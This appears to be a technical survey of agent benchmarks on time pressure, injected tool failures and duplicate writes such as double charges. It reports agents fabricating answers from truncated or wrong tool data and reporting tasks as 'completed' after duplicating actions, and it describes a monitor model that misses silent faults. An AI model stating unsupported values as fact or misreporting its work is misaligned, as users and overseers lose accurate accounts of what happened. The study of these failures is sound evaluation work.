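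Instant mode removes this dependence but also makes long thinking free, so it can't reward an agent for thinking only as much as the deadline allows. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, try something in between. Their benchmark has 50 web and game tasks, such as winning an auction before the bidding closes. They criticise tests such as Gaia2 because these "tie evaluation to deployment-specific inference speed". Their "token clock" instead moves simulated time by the number of tokens the model generates:

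Δt = n / κ

Here n is the number of tokens, including hidden reasoning, and κ is the exchange rate, set at 64 tokens per simulated second. In one real-time run, Gemini 3.8 Flash used 1,501 tokens and took 12.5 seconds to choose a move in a board game with a 10-second limit. The token clock would count the same response as 23.5 seconds, regardless of who served the model or how busy the servers were.

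Most of the drop in scores between a paused world and real time remained when Tang and colleagues used the token clock to take out serving speed. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks with the world paused, 30% under the token clock and 14% in real time. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 70%, 34% and 24%. With less reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 did better under the token clock (44%) but worse with the world paused (62%), the same trade-off that GPT-5 showed on Gaia2. Kimi-K3 instead improved from 24% to 36% under the token clock when it reasoned more.

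Serving speed does affect the models' ranking, however. At high effort, GPT-Realtime-2, a model built for fast replies, ranked third of six in real time and fifth under the token clock. Scores under the token clock also depend on how many tokens count as one second. At low effort, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% at 32 tokens per second and 44% at 64. The token clock also counts the same time for a token from a small, fast model as for one from a large, slow model, although a user with a deadline would notice the difference. The score with measured time is therefore more useful for choosing a service, and the token clock is more useful for comparing how well models budget their thinking.

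### Newer results

Meta tested models from 2024 and 2025. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on part of Gaia2. With a simple loop like Meta's, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 21.9% of the Time tasks, Gemini-3-Flash 25.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 28.1%. The paper's best result, 37.5%, came from a system in which a lead agent assigns work to helpers that can ask for new instructions partway through. Several other systems with helpers did worse than a single agent, and one, MAS², solved no Time tasks with Gemini-3-Flash.

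These scores are higher than those from 2025, but comparing them directly would be unfair because Feng and colleagues used a different harness and only 32 Time tasks, so each task is worth about 3 points. The higher scores also don't prove that models have become faster, since the choice of clock alone changed the score of GPT-5 (high) by 34 points.

Other new benchmarks have applied a running clock to games. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of actions in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six games when the game paused for each response. When the game kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Jev's average rose to 24.19 when GPT-6.1-sol studied its failures between games and wrote instructions for it.

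In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) combined fast and slow thinking in one agent. As time pressure grew, it outperformed agents that used only one of the two.

Pan and colleagues also separate response latency from "action age", the time between the agent's last look at the world and the moment its action takes effect. Action age can be longer because a finished decision may have to wait for its turn. It is more useful for an agent that charges customers or books seats, because it measures how out of date the agent's information is when it acts. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) notes that a paused world still works well for coding and most computer use, where little changes unless the agent acts.

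### Several actions at the same moment

Some Time tasks require several actions at almost the same moment. Froger and colleagues admit that their harness, which makes one call at a time, "cannot fully express" such tasks, and *ARE* says some may be unsolvable with it. The grader's window is 30 seconds wide, so an agent that needs 10 seconds per step can fit in at most four actions that are due together. At 40 seconds per step, it can fit in only one. Some failures on this split therefore come from the harness and would happen even with a flawless model.

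Froger and colleagues tested a harness that lets the model request several calls in one response. On Time tasks, it saved GPT-5 (low) an average of 207 seconds, but the model's score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 8.1% to 9.5%. The researchers conclude that the models are the main obstacle, not the harness. That is plausible for these models, which scored far lower than in instant mode with either harness. But the new harness only bundles calls. An agent still can't watch for messages while it thinks about something else, and an environment that allowed this would also need rules for overlapping calls.

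### The Noise split

Gaia2's Noise version also tests how agents handle unreliable tools. Each tool call fails at random with a probability of 0.1, so an agent that makes 20 calls has an 88% chance of at least one failure. The Noise version also changes some tools' descriptions or parameters and adds about ten irrelevant events per minute, such as spam emails. GPT-5 (high) scored highest, at 35.4%, followed by the thinking version of Claude 4 Sonnet at 31.2%. Most models scored below 20%.

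Froger and colleagues also tested Claude 4 Sonnet at different noise levels. It solved 31.2% of the 160 scenarios without noise, 35.0% with a little, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% at the highest. The small initial rise could easily be due to chance, but the later fall is too large to explain that way. Because failures, changed tools and spam increase together, the experiment can't show which of them caused the fall.

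The failures are also easy to handle. Froger and colleagues describe them as execution failures, which suggests that the action didn't happen and the agent can safely try again. They don't list lost replies among the disturbances. Gaia2's grader could already score a test with lost replies, because an agent that repeated a successful write would exceed the expected number of writes and fail.

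## Tests that inject tool failures into otherwise fixed tasks

Fault injection tests how agents handle tool failures, without adding the other disturbances in Gaia2's Noise version. Researchers take a task with working tools, make one tool fail in a chosen way at a chosen point, and compare the result with runs without the failure. Engineers have long tested ordinary software this way, sometimes on live services. Tests on agents have repeatedly shown that they cope much better with an error message than with wrong data that looks normal.

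### A test with real files

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduces a test environment called RetryRealistic. Its eight tools let an agent read and write files, look through directories, run shell commands, query databases, send web requests and do arithmetic. The files are in a real directory whose permissions the operating system enforces, the databases run on SQLite, and a local web server answers requests with prepared data. Every run starts from a fresh copy. The shortest solutions to the 30 tasks take two to seven tool calls. Each task has a known answer and an alternative route to it in case the main one fails.

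Each task has a target action, such as reading a particular file, and the first call that matches it triggers the fault. Three of the nine fault types (timeouts, network errors and locked databases) are transient, and each retry succeeds with probability 0.5. The other six are persistent, so the agent has to find the data elsewhere or report that it is unavailable. One of these, partial data, returns a truncated result without an error.

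Four models made 2,100 runs with an injected fault. Claude Opus 5.5 judged each run by comparing the final answer with the known correct answer. It counted a run as a fabrication if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported a problem or gave no result. In one fabrication, a truncated read returned half of the sales records, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue instead of the correct $48,750.

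| Fault | What a retry returns | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial data | Partial data again | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Malformed output | The same corrupted output | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Permission denied | The same error | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Timeout | The right result half the time | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Network error | The right result half the time | 58.3 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
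| Login required | The same error | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Program exits with an error | The same error | 55.6 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| File or record not found | The same error | 58.6 | 11.1 | 30.3 |
| Database locked | The right result half the time | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, answered correctly in 19% of its runs and fabricated in 26%. DeepSeek-V4 was correct in 68% and fabricated in 6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct in 63% but fabricated in 19%, so a high success rate doesn't guarantee a low fabrication rate. The four models tested did not include the strongest available in late 2026, which may do better.

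Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Their data support this, but both effects are small. The fault type accounts for 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model for 3.8%.

### Why agents fabricate

On persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried at most once. These results don't fit the explanation that agents fabricate as a last resort, after retries have failed. The comparison is weak evidence by itself, because a call that returns partial data never visibly fails, so those runs mostly fall into the low-retry group whatever the agent does.

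A second experiment, by Kaynar and colleagues, gives better evidence because it changed only what the tool returned and kept the task, the target and the persistence of the fault the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when the tool reported that the data was unavailable. The difference between the partial-data and unavailable-data rates was large for DeepSeek-V4 (25% against 0%) and small for Llama 3.1 8B (37% against 33%).

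The researchers call the cause "silent ingestion," meaning that the agent accepts bad data the first time it sees it and bases its answer on it. When a fault returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. Further retries would have returned bad data again, so they could have helped only by making the agent suspicious. The agent needed to notice that something was missing and look for another source.

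Other fault-injection tests confirm that errors without a warning are the hardest for models to handle. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on ToolMaze, a benchmark of simulated tools in which many tasks can be completed by several routes. Even when the prompt said that tools might fail, the models recovered from 81% of one-off visible errors but only about 28% of one-off wrong results. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into BFCL's multi-turn tasks. The six models tested treated a tool's output as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. The models also reported problems in 26.8% of fault-free runs where the call had succeeded, so some of the detections may be false alarms. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which introduces the benchmark ToolBench-X, attributes failures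 more to missed anomalies and ineffective recovery than to a lack of tool calls or computing time.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models' rate of noticing problems was 9.3 percentage points lower and their rate of changing their next action was 10.4 points higher, but their recovery rate was about the same. These results can both be true, because removing written reasoning from one model is different from comparing two separately trained models. Kraishan also counted a problem as noticed only if the agent mentioned it.

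Warnings in the prompt don't reliably help either. In RetryRealistic, an instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but left it at about 40% for partial data, because the agent hadn't noticed that anything was wrong. In Kraishan's test, a line asking agents to check every result made no difference. ToolMaze's longer warning, which also describes recovery strategies, worked much better for some models, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on tasks with one-off wrong results from 7% to 43%. Zhu and colleagues used this warning only on tasks with faults, so their results don't show whether it also makes agents distrust good data.

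### What a monitor can and cannot catch

Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that watches the agent and can send it corrections. In an early version, a language model just judged whether the final answer was fabricated. It rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones because it could not check the facts.

The final version of the monitor relies mostly on ordinary code. It extracts the main values from the answer and checks whether any of them appeared in a tool's output. If the answer contains no checkable value, the monitor prompts the agent to restate the answer. For sums, averages and counts, the code repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved. A language model then checks only whether the agent answered the right question. The agent may revise its answer once after a rejection, so a mistaken rejection does not necessarily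 make a correct run fail.

The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. It averaged 6.4 model calls per run, on top of the agent's own 11 steps, mainly to supervise the agent after errors. With Claude Haiku 4.5, however, both fabrication and correct answers decreased.

With the monitor, fabrication in runs with partial data fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor starts supervising after an error, and truncated data doesn't cause one, so the monitor never acted in 224 of these 324 runs. The code checks don't help much either, because if the agent correctly adds up half of the sales records, every number in its answer agrees with what the tools returned.

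### Fault intensity as a dial

RetryRealistic places one fault at a known point. A simpler design makes calls fail at random and varies the failure rate. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this in planning tasks whose tools look up stored files, rejecting calls with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The one model tested this way scored noticeably lower even at 0.1, especially on longer tasks. It averaged 156 steps per task, so if each step is one call, it would get about 16 rejections per task at that rate. Scores under random failures therefore also depend on how many calls an agent makes.

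ReliabilityBench (Gupta, 2025) separately varies the wording of the task and the reliability of the tools. In its best-known result, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when Gupta replaced words with synonyms, reordered the requirements and added irrelevant details. This drop measures sensitivity to phrasing, not how well the agent handles broken tools.

The other parameter controls infrastructure faults such as timeouts, rate limits and incomplete responses. At the level Gupta tested, about 17.5% of tool calls go wrong. This reduced the success rate by 7.5 percentage points for a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, and by 10 points for Reflexion, a design in which the agent also reflects on its failures. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52.

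Gupta then tested one kind of fault at a time. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with incomplete responses and 93.75% with rate limits. Gupta reports that agents sometimes abandoned the task after a rate-limit error instead of retrying. But each figure comes from only 80 runs, so the gap between timeouts and rate limits is four runs. The score for incomplete responses looks better than RetryRealistic's result for partial data, but the tasks and grading differ. ReliabilityBench checks whether the agent reached the right final state, such as a confirmed booking, while RetryRealistic checks what the agent told the user.

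Agents don't always handle visible errors well, however. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) placed a proxy between web-browsing agents and the websites in three existing benchmarks to add failures without changing the agents or the sites. On WebArena, an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded in 12.4% of tasks without faults, 5.3% with server errors and 3.7% with network errors. With network errors, it stopped after about 3 steps on average instead of 13. Instructing the agent to refresh the page after a temporary error raised its success rate with network errors from 3.7% to 7.1%. The same instruction restored almost all of the lost performance on a second benchmark, from 2% to 41%, but didn't help on a third. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer agents may be less likely to stop early.

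### Repeating exactly the same failure

When faults are random, two agents may face different ones, and a developer who fixes how an agent handles a fault can't be sure that the next run will include it. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) avoids this by attaching a written fault plan to each of 6,800 tasks involving files, schedules, searches and database records. The plan can make a tool fail on its third call, for example, or whenever an argument matches a pattern. It can also use probabilities, but a fixed random seed makes the outcome the same each time.

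Every task also limits the number of steps, tool calls and retries, and an agent that exceeds its retry budget fails. To measure efficiency, Sigdel and Baral calculate the share of tasks that an agent solves within k tool calls:

S(k) = (1/N) × (number of tasks solved with at most k tool calls)

N is the total number of tasks. An agent that succeeds only by retrying dozens of times gets a low score for small values of k.

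So far, Sigdel and Baral have published results only for three rule-based programs, so the results don't measure how language models perform. All three programs solved 25% of the tasks, whether k was 4, 8, 16 or 32. Two of them recovered from about half of the timeouts. None solved any task with a rate limit or an authorisation fault, so the results don't show whether those tasks are hard or impossible. The benchmark doesn't model variation in network delays.

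Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, make failures repeatable on a developer's own agent and tools. AgentCheck connects to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking them to language models, and works in three stages:

1. The agent does the task with its real tools while AgentCheck records every response.
2. The agent does the task again. AgentCheck answers calls that match the recording with the stored responses, but changes one of them, for instance into a timeout. If the agent then makes calls that are not in the recording, they go to the real tools.
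3. The developer adds a fix, such as automatic retries, and AgentCheck runs the task with the same fault to see whether the problem has gone.

Mazumder and Lia tested five agents, each a combination of a model and a harness, on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. The best agent passed 105 and the worst, based on Llama 3.3 70B, passed 77. Most agents handled timeouts and other execution errors almost perfectly but passed only about half of the scenarios with outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. In one scenario, a user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, with the year attached. Three of the five agents presented that figure as current.

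Automatic retries raised the number of timeout scenarios the Llama agent passed from 3 to 10 out of 10. On outdated data, it passed 4 scenarios without retries and 3 with them. A retry helps when the harness can recognise a failure, but an outdated figure looks like an ordinary result. Handling outdated data would require something else, such as a rule that compares the date of the data with what the user asked for.

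### Does the test need a real system?

Kaynar and colleagues argue that simulated tools are inadequate for studying recovery, because error messages written by hand differ from real ones and simulated writes may not change anything. Their strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which agents could repair a file's permissions, which would be impossible if the tool merely returned the text "permission denied". RetryRealistic normally prevents agents from changing permissions. When the researchers lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4 repaired the permissions itself, and its correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%.

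A real system seems unnecessary, though, for the main finding that agents handle unannounced errors worst. ToolMaze and BFCL also found this, although ToolMaze uses simulated tools and prepared responses, and BFCL's services are Python objects. Even in RetryRealistic, the operating system or web server produces only three of the nine faults. Software between the agent and the tools creates the other six, including partial data, the fault that causes the most fabrication.

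Recovery depends on whether the fault exists in the state of the environment or only in the message the agent receives. A simulated file system could offer the same permission repair as a real one if its designers made it store permissions, enforce them and let the agent change them. A real system also allows repairs that nobody planned. No one has yet run the same tasks and faults on both kinds of system to measure how much the difference affects scores.

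### Does the fault test what it is supposed to?

A fault tied to a particular call has no effect if the agent never makes that call. In RetryRealistic, this happened in 118 of the 2,100 runs. In another 84, the partial-data fault fired but changed nothing, for example because the query returned only one row. Kaynar and colleagues kept all these runs in their results, so the 38.3% fabrication rate for partial data probably understates how often agents fabricate when data is missing.

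Kraishan excluded runs in which the fault never fired, leaving 1,694 of 1,920. This avoids diluting the results but biases the sample toward runs in which the agent chose to call the broken tool. When the fault was a missing tool, it fired in only 71% of runs. ToolMaze reduces this problem by attaching the fault to whichever of several equivalent tools the agent tries first, and it calculates recovery rates only from runs in which the agent encountered the fault.

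Agents' results also vary when no fault is injected. In Kraishan's test, two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout matched a fault-free run 59.6% of the time, which is within normal variation. Of the four faults tested, only the loss of a tool clearly made a difference, lowering the match rate to 39.9%. If Kraishan had assumed that fault-free runs always match, all four faults would have looked harmful.

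Even when a fault fires, it may not test what the researchers think it does. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) ask what the agent could have known when it made its mistake. One of their faults, in τ-bench's airline tasks, blocks a change to a reservation but still returns "success". The agent can discover that the change failed by reading the reservation again. If it tells the customer that the flight has changed, it may have ignored evidence of the failure, or it may never have seen any.

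Across five models, agents relied on the false "success" in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of the 101, they never saw the unchanged reservation, and in 27 they saw it only after relying on the false reply. Only in the remaining 17 had they already seen evidence against the reply when they relied on it. In the other 84, the agents didn't check in time, which is a different weakness from disregarding evidence and needs a different remedy. Whether they should have checked is also debatable, since according to the tool's description, "success" meant the change had gone through.

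How often agents checked depended on the model and on small interface details. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before using the result in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not see it in any of its 30. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation again, runs with such a check fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the agents relied on the false reply in all 115.

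He and colleagues also distinguish preventing an error from admitting it later and from repairing its effects. Of the 27 agents that saw the evidence too late, 26 no longer maintained the false claim at the end. Those agents revised what they believed or reported, but the customer's flight may still be unchanged.

The same distinction applies to RetryRealistic's results on partial data. An agent that overlooks a message such as "showing 50 of 100 rows" makes a worse mistake than one that receives 50 rows with no hint that more exist. Kaynar and colleagues count either case as a fabrication if the agent reports the wrong total.

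### What happened to the failed write?

Failed writes are much simpler in most of these tests than on a real network, because a timeout always means that the write didn't happen and retrying is safe. ReliabilityBench returns an injected timeout error without running the tool. ToolMisuseBench also applies its faults before the tool runs, and ToolMaze replaces the tool's response with a prepared one.

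In SSCBench, the tool reports success although nothing has changed, which is the reverse of a lost acknowledgement. RetryRealistic uses real files that a failed write could alter, but its grade depends on the final answer, so an unwanted extra write doesn't lower the grade if the answer is right. WAREX's proxy could let a website accept an order and then show the agent an error page, but Kara and colleagues report success rates, delays and costs without counting how often an action took effect.

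AgentCheck could cause a double charge. Suppose a developer uses it to test the shop's agent with a live `charge_customer` tool. The recording run charges the customer 100 dollars. In the next run, AgentCheck replaces the stored reply with a timeout, and the automatic retry calls the tool again. The recording contains no second charge, so the call would presumably go to the real payment service and charge another 100 dollars. The agent would still pass, because the rule for timeouts requires only that it acknowledge the failure and not invent a result. Mazumder and Lia recommend read-only or isolated tools for this kind of testing.

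## Limbo: writes whose outcome the agent cannot see

In most fault-injection tests, an agent can safely retry after a timeout because the failed write never ran. Limbo is a simulated world in which the write may have run or may still run later. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) used Limbo at Microsoft to test whether a better model, a better harness or better tools would best prevent double charges and duplicate emails. Over 25,930 runs, which of these worked best depended on whether an immediate check could reveal what had happened to the write.

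### Six services with different rules

Limbo's six services differ in which writes are safe to repeat and in how the agent can check them.

| Service | Safe to repeat | Not safe to repeat | How the agent can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billing | Refunds; charges sent with a key | Charges sent without a key | A list of charges, always up to date |
| Social media | Mastodon posts sent with a key | All other posts | A list of posts, up to 3 minutes behind on Weibo; none on X |
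| Tickets | Status changes | New tickets, comments | A list of recent tickets, up to date; a search up to 2 minutes behind |
| Email | None | Every message | A Sent folder, up to 2 minutes behind |
| Database | Updates that insert a row only if it is missing | Plain inserts, single or in batches | Queries, always up to date |
| Deployment | None | Starting a deployment | A list of deployments, always up to date |

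Li calls these rules the tool's contract. Of the eleven kinds of write that are not naturally idempotent, only two accept an idempotency key.

There are twelve task templates, such as announcing a software release on two platforms, opening a ticket and emailing a summary. The longest needs about ten writes across five services. Every instruction ends with a request that each action happen exactly once.

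Three other tools help with uncertainty. `wait` moves a virtual clock forward. `escalate_to_human` asks a simulated operator, who can see what really happened to any write that returned an error. The operator answers after 15 simulated minutes. `finish` files a final report, in which the agent can list operations whose outcome it doesn't know.

### Twelve faults, grouped by what the agent sees

Each fault applies to one chosen write, such as the second charge in a billing task. If the agent's first attempt at that write is invalid, the environment returns the ordinary error and applies the fault to the next valid attempt. Every model therefore faces the same fault in the same world.

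| What the agent sees | What really happened | How to complete the task exactly once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeout | The write never ran | Check, then send again |
| Timeout | The write ran and the reply got lost | Check, then move on |
| Timeout | The write runs 90 seconds after the request | Send again with the same key, or wait and ask the operator |
| Timeout | The write runs between 40 seconds and 2 hours after the request | Send again with the same key |
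| Server error (500) | The write never ran | Check, then send again |
| Server error (500) | The write ran | Check, then move on |
| Timeout on a batch | Only the first half of the rows went in | Check, then send the missing rows |
| Success | The write ran twice | Send a key with the first request |
| Temporarily unavailable (503) | The write never ran | Send again |
| Rate limit (429) | The write never ran | Wait, then send again |
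| Permanently unavailable (503) | The write never ran | Impossible; stop and report |
| Renamed field (400) | The write never ran | Correct the arguments |

The four single-write timeouts look identical to the agent, byte for byte, and the two server errors look identical to each other. A late commit takes effect at its scheduled time regardless of what the agent does. Requests still in progress at the end of a run finish before grading, so grading includes any late duplicates.

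### Counting what took effect

Limbo keeps a hidden effect ledger, and an ordinary program grades each run from this ledger and the final state. For each effect j that the task requires, let rⱼ be the required number, xⱼ the number that occurred during the run, and ℓⱼ the number still in place at the end. An effect that the agent later undid counts towards xⱼ but not ℓⱼ.

- Task success: ℓⱼ ≥ rⱼ for every j, and the agent has damaged no unrelated record.
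- Exactly-once success: task success, and xⱼ ≤ rⱼ for every j.

An agent that charges a customer twice and refunds one payment has r = 1, x = 2 and ℓ = 1. It achieves task success but not exactly-once success. Task success is lenient, because an agent that never refunds the second payment also achieves it. A strict comparison of final databases, like τ-bench's, would fail the run with no refund.

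### Why checking is not enough

Li calls two hidden outcomes s and s′ observation-equivalent for a reply o if

P(o | s) = P(o | s′)

and every read gives the same result under both until the write's effect becomes visible. After a lost acknowledgement, one look at an up-to-date list shows the agent that the write ran. A late commit looks exactly like a lost request until it takes effect, and by then the agent may have sent the write again.

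Li proves that no agent can avoid this by checking alone. In the proof, a write that accepts no key times out at time t₀. The request never runs in world A, but runs after a further delay δ in world B. Reads show an effect only λ after it happens. The agent may follow any policy that chooses actions from what it has observed and always completes the task in world A within some time T.

1. In world A, the task can only be completed by sending the write again. The agent therefore does so by t₀ + T.
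2. In world B, every read gives the same result as in world A until the original write becomes visible at t₀ + δ + λ.
3. If δ is greater than T + λ, the agent in world B has seen exactly what it would have seen in world A at the moment it sends the write again. It therefore sends it in world B too.
4. The original then takes effect as well, and the action has happened twice.

For example, suppose the shop's agent charges a customer 100 dollars through a service that accepts no idempotency keys and whose list of charges lags by 2 minutes. After a timeout, the agent checks the list every minute and sends the charge again after 10 minutes if it has found nothing. If the original charge goes through 13 minutes after the timeout, all ten checks come back empty, the agent charges again, and the customer pays 200 dollars. A more capable model or more frequent checks would not help, because the original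 charge has not yet gone through when the agent checks. An agent that waits an hour fails in the same way if the delay is 63 minutes.

If the delay has a known limit, an empty list can prove that the charge didn't happen. For example, if the service guarantees that no request takes effect more than 5 minutes after its timeout, an empty list is proof once the agent has waited 5 + 2 = 7 minutes before checking. In general, the agent has to wait Δ + λ, where Δ is the limit. Li notes that few real interfaces document such a limit, and none of Limbo's tools do.

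An agent can also avoid the duplicate if it stops trying to finish the task alone and, for instance, asks someone who can see inside the service. Alternatively, the service could report that the outcome is not yet known. In *FinalityBench* (2026), a test of payment decisions, the most authoritative query returns "unknown" until the outcome exists. This avoids a misleading "no", but the agent still has to wait, and the customer cancels if the order misses its shipping deadline.

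### Why one key is enough

If the service accepts idempotency keys, the agent can resend a write with the same key until it gets a confirmation. Li proves that this works for all five hidden outcomes: the write never ran, ran, will run late, ran in part or arrived twice.

The action happens at most once because the service acts on each key only once, and every copy of the request carries the same key, including the delayed original and any copy the network makes. It happens at least once because the agent keeps retrying until the service confirms it. In the example, the retry at minute 10 charges the customer 100 dollars. When the service gets to the original at minute 13, it finds the key already used and does nothing.

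The proof depends on several conditions. The first attempt has to carry the key, since a key added on the retry can't stop an original that has none. The service has to remember the key for longer than the longest delay. It also has to handle keys correctly while a request is still in progress. Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, simulates a service that gets this wrong by looking up the key only when a request arrives, and only among finished requests:

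1. The original arrives, passes the lookup and waits.
2. The retry arrives with the same key, also passes because nothing has finished yet, and takes effect.
3. The original then takes effect without a second lookup, which makes two charges with one key.

A service can prevent this by reserving the key as soon as the first request arrives. The IETF's *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025), a draft internet standard, recommends answering a retry with a conflict error if the original request is still running.

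The last condition is that a retry must finish work that stopped halfway. According to Stripe, the second version of its API retries failed or partly failed work to completion when possible. The first version avoids the duplicate but replays a stored server error, so an agent that waits for a confirmation may never get one. In tests where agents crash, *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) likewise found that suppressing duplicates and settling an uncertain outcome are separate properties.

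### What nine models did

In the main experiment, Li ran nine models in a simple harness and injected eleven of the twelve faults, saving the twelfth, the late commit with a variable delay, for later. The table shows how often each model duplicated a write, as a percentage. The first column of results covers lost acknowledgements, misleading server errors and half-finished batches, all of which the agent can resolve by checking.

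| Model | Checking resolves it | Late commit | Redelivery | Exactly-once success, all faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6-astra | 0 | 25 | 74 | 79 |
| GPT-6-sol | 0 | 46 | 74 | 77 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1 | 65 | 74 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 68 | 74 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 59 | 74 | 69 |
| Grok 4.7 | 11 | 72 | 75 | 71 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43 | 70 | 75 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21 | 71 | 75 | 71 |
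| GPT-4.1 | 83 | 84 | 85 | 51 |

Li treats the first six as frontier models. These models duplicated the write in only 0.5% of runs after a lost acknowledgement, because they nearly always checked before retrying, and in 8% after a misleading server error. The combined rates for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini were 18% after a lost acknowledgement and 47% after a misleading server error. Li leaves GPT-4.1 out of the combined figures because it completed only 87% of its planned runs.

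When a write committed late, the frontier models duplicated it in 56% of runs. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a release on LinkedIn, and its post timed out. It listed the recent posts, didn't find its own, posted again, and finished the task with the status "completed". The original post also appeared, ninety seconds after the first request. GPT-6-astra, facing the same fault, asked the operator and posted only once.

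All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending the write produced a duplicate. Almost all of them were using a list that lags, and they waited for the documented lag, counting from the error. An email that goes out 90 seconds after the request can take another 120 seconds to reach the Sent folder, so an agent has to wait up to 210 seconds, and it can't know about the first 90. In nearly all of the 84 runs where the agent never resent the write, the write took effect exactly once.

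Redelivery led to duplicates in 74% of the frontier models' runs, but this is little evidence about the models themselves, because the agent sees an ordinary success. If a write without an idempotency key arrives twice, it takes effect twice unless it is naturally idempotent. The nearly identical rates for eight of the nine models mostly reflect the share of Limbo's writes that don't accept a key.

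The models duplicated fewer writes when they had no way to check. On X, which offers no list of posts, the frontier models asked the operator in 87% of runs where the faulty write had taken effect or was about to. They duplicated 13% of such writes, compared with 28% where an up-to-date list existed and 31% where the list lagged. When a list existed, they usually trusted it. The advantage may be smaller in practice, since the operator in Limbo's normal setup always answers correctly, and X is the only service tested without a list. When the reply got lost and the agent checked before sending again, it produced a duplicate in 13.4% of runs with a lagging list and 0.8% with an up-to-date one.

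Agents were not simply reckless, since they completed the task in 99% of runs and produced a duplicate in 0.6% when the write had never run. They also couldn't tell the hidden outcomes apart. Their first action after a timeout was the same in 87% of paired runs that differed only in whether the write had gone through, about as often as in two runs under identical conditions (82%).

### The model or the tool?

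To compare the causes, Li fitted a statistical model that predicts which runs contain a duplicate and divided its explanatory power among the factors. When the agent can resolve the fault by checking, the choice of language model accounts for 53% of the explained variance and the tool's contract for 30%. Under late commits and redelivery, the contract accounts for 81% and the language model for 8%. Part of that 81% results from the test's design, because a redelivered write without a key always takes effect twice.

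A second experiment gives better evidence because it changes only the contract. Li let every write that wasn't already idempotent accept a key, said so in the tool descriptions, and repeated the runs with four models. The agents attached keys in 98% of runs without further prompting. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% under late commits, from 74% to 7% under redelivery, and from 28% to 4% overall.

The remaining duplicates after late commits came from agents that used keys incorrectly. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. In 56 others, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those retries produced a duplicate. Twice, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries produced a duplicate.

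### Waiting instead of keys

Li also measured how long an agent without idempotency keys would have to wait before repeating a write. The harness holds back any repeated write until a set time plus the documented lag has passed since the original request. It then checks the list and sends the write again only if the original is missing. Times are average simulated minutes per run.

| Policy | Exactly-once, 90-second delay | Minutes | Exactly-once, delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Minutes |
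| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent decides alone | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | not tested | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |

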